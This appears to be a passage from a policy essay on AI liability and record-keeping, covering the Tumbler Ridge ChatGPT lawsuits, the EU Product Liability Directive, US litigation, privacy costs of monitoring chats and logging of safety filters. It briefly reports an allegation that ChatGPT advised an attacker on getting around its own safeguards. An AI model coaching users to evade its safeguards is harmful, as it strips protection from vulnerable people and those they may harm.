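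On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal all of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. She ordered their release on 8 December, apart from material on weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she was not persuaded by the company's arguments from Canadian privacy law or by the argument that a US statute protecting electronic communications applied to ChatGPT.

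Four days later OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. It argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn, and that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) adds that, by the company's account, ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. But *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot had advised the attacker on how to get around its safeguards. Neither the refusals nor the worst excerpts show how ChatGPT behaved overall, which is a good reason to let people outside the case read the logs.

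If the court accepts OpenAI's argument about duty, premise 2 will fail in the case whose facts seemed to suit it best. The company could have detected a danger, reviewed it and recorded its decision, and still owe nothing for not warning the police. The plaintiffs would still have other arguments. The first families to sue also alleged that ChatGPT was a dangerously defective product (Michigan Public, 2026), a claim about what the software itself did.

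### The EU's new product liability rules

Records help victims more when the law attaches consequences to them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.

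Suppose a provider starts selling the emergency-call tool in 2027, a stroke patient dies, and her husband sues. He has to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her death. Once he has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a recording of her slurred speech and evidence that the tool ranked her call low, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected.

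If the provider doesn't comply, the court must presume the tool was defective. It must do the same if the husband shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the death. Once he has established a defect, the court must presume it caused the harm if such defects typically cause harm of that kind. In a case so technical that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The provider can try to rebut each presumption, and good logs may be its best evidence.

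A provider that never kept logs has nothing to disclose, so the presumption against companies that withhold evidence may not apply to it. One of the directive's recitals partly closes this gap. It gives a product that lacks the legally required means of logging as an example of a breach that can lead to a presumption of defect. However, the AI Act's logging requirement for high-risk AI systems has been delayed until December 2027.

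Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was within its control. A company that can still send updates has that control. If the provider learns in March that the tool misjudges slurred speech and sends no fix, it cannot answer a claim in June by proving that the tool was safe when sold.

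This is close to premise 2, except that the husband doesn't have to prove what the company knew, so a company gains less by not monitoring. In the earlier calculation, this raises *a*, the chance of winning against a company without monitoring.

The directive still has large gaps. It doesn't count discrimination on its own as damage, so a woman rejected by a hiring tool would need to rely on another law. It excludes information as such from the definition of a product, and lawyers will probably argue over whether a chatbot's harmful advice is a software defect or just information. Products already on sale mostly stay under the 1985 rules. The stroke patient's husband can't use the directive unless he finds out that software ranked the call.

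### The position in the United States

American victims rely mainly on state law, and some basic questions remain open. A chatbot company may argue that its product's words are protected speech. In an earlier case that a family brought against Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, the judge rejected that argument at an early stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In April 2026 another federal judge declined to halt a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge based this ruling on the overlap with cases in state courts, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI was at fault.

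Plaintiffs can demand internal documents before trial, and these are often more useful to them than any incident report. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from an opponent, a federal court can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company. But that rule covers records the company should have preserved because it expected a lawsuit, and does not penalise a company for never creating records.

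Evidence rules are also meant to avoid penalizing defendants for making repairs. Federal courts do not let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect, but may allow it for some other purposes. California's courts apply a similar rule to negligence but not to strict product liability. Evidence of OpenAI's newer safeguards might therefore be admissible on some of the Raine family's claims but not others.

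Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system in California has not been able to argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Criminal liability is harder to establish. Fischer and Presta point out that the federal statute on computer hacking requires intentional access, which is difficult to prove when an agent acted without instructions.

State governments have also started to act as forums. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October with separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares those suits to the recently settled claims against Meta. A state attorney general can afford a long case that a family could not. Settlement is a risk here too, because a company may pay and promise reforms before anyone establishes what it knew.

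### The cost of watching users

A company can only detect danger in a conversation by examining it. Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert cited in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, doubts that AI understands distress well enough to respond properly, but also warns that human moderation of chats would raise privacy concerns. Users who expect a stranger to read about their suicidal thoughts may not disclose them, and would then lose any help the chatbot would have given.

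Mistaken police referrals do more harm. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning violence, and that its reviewers refer 90 of them. If they also refer one in 10,000 of the other users, the police will receive the names of about 10,000 people who were not planning violence. OpenAI cites the distress that police visits can cause as a reason for caution, and a visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis. A lower referral threshold might have helped in Tumbler Ridge, but nobody can judge the new threshold without knowing how many people OpenAI refers and how many of them posed a threat.

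Holding a provider to account usually requires much less data than monitoring its users. The forum needs to know what the provider did, so a log could record the time, the type of danger, the monitor's score, the software version and the action taken, without the conversation. The provider would keep the text only when a person reviewed the case, and only for a limited time. Investigators would still need some full conversations to judge whether the interventions were right. They could read a random sample under a duty of confidentiality, and ask a court for the rest when somebody has been hurt.

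### Blame for the person at the end

Many safeguards hand difficult cases to a human operator, who may then take the blame for a system fault in place of the company. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that buckles to protect the passengers.

In March 2018 a test car running Uber's driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but had never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was driving. The board blamed the safety driver's inattention and criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver, who was looking down in camera footage, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

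Records can make this problem worse, because they often describe the operator in more detail than anyone else. The emergency-call tool's log might show that a dispatcher dismissed a warning at 2.11 a.m., but probably not that she had already received 60 false warnings that night or that a manager had left the second post on the shift unfilled. An authority that reads only the log will therefore blame only the dispatcher.

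Providers and deployers should therefore record their own decisions with the same care, including changes to alarm thresholds, the share of false alarms and the number of staff on duty. The new Product Liability Directive helps a little, since a manufacturer owes a victim the same compensation even if a third party's mistake contributed to the harm. The dispatcher's error would not reduce what the provider owes, though the provider might be able to recover part of it from the dispatch centre afterwards.

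### Two providers with the same filter

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell emergency-call tools with identical safeguards. Whenever a tool ranks a call low, a second program checks it for slurred speech and passes the call to a senior dispatcher if it detects any. This second program catches 95% of the stroke calls that the tool ranked too low. Alder logs every catch and sends its customers and the authority a monthly table, while Birch keeps no record.

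Both companies then release an equally faulty update, and the number of stroke calls each tool ranks too low rises from 5 to 40 a week. The safeguard catches 38 and misses 2. If one missed call in 20 ends in death or serious injury, each company has about one such case every ten weeks.

In those ten weeks Alder would log 380 catches, compared with about 48 in a normal period, and its customers would notice the increase in the first monthly table. They could ask Alder what had changed and stop using the update. Birch's customers and the authority would see one death, which might look like bad luck.

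Mitigation without records can make a company less accountable even while it makes people safer. Birch's safeguard makes the fault harder to find than it would be with no safeguard. Without one, 40 missed calls a week would lead to about two deaths or serious injuries, and somebody would soon investigate. The safeguard prevents 19 of every 20 of these harms, so it is plainly worth having. But it also leaves fewer events that could prompt an investigation, and Birch has put nothing in their place.

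The market may reward the wrong company. A journalist could report that Alder's tool made 380 dangerous errors in ten weeks, but would find no comparable figure for Birch. A plaintiff would also have far more evidence against Alder. Few companies would therefore choose Alder's policy, which is a strong argument for requiring it of both.

California has a similar requirement for companion chatbots. From July 2027, their operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This raw count will rise with use, and it leaves out every case the filter missed. Alder's table has the same weakness, so the authority should compare a sample of the calls the safeguard let through with the hospitals' later diagnoses.
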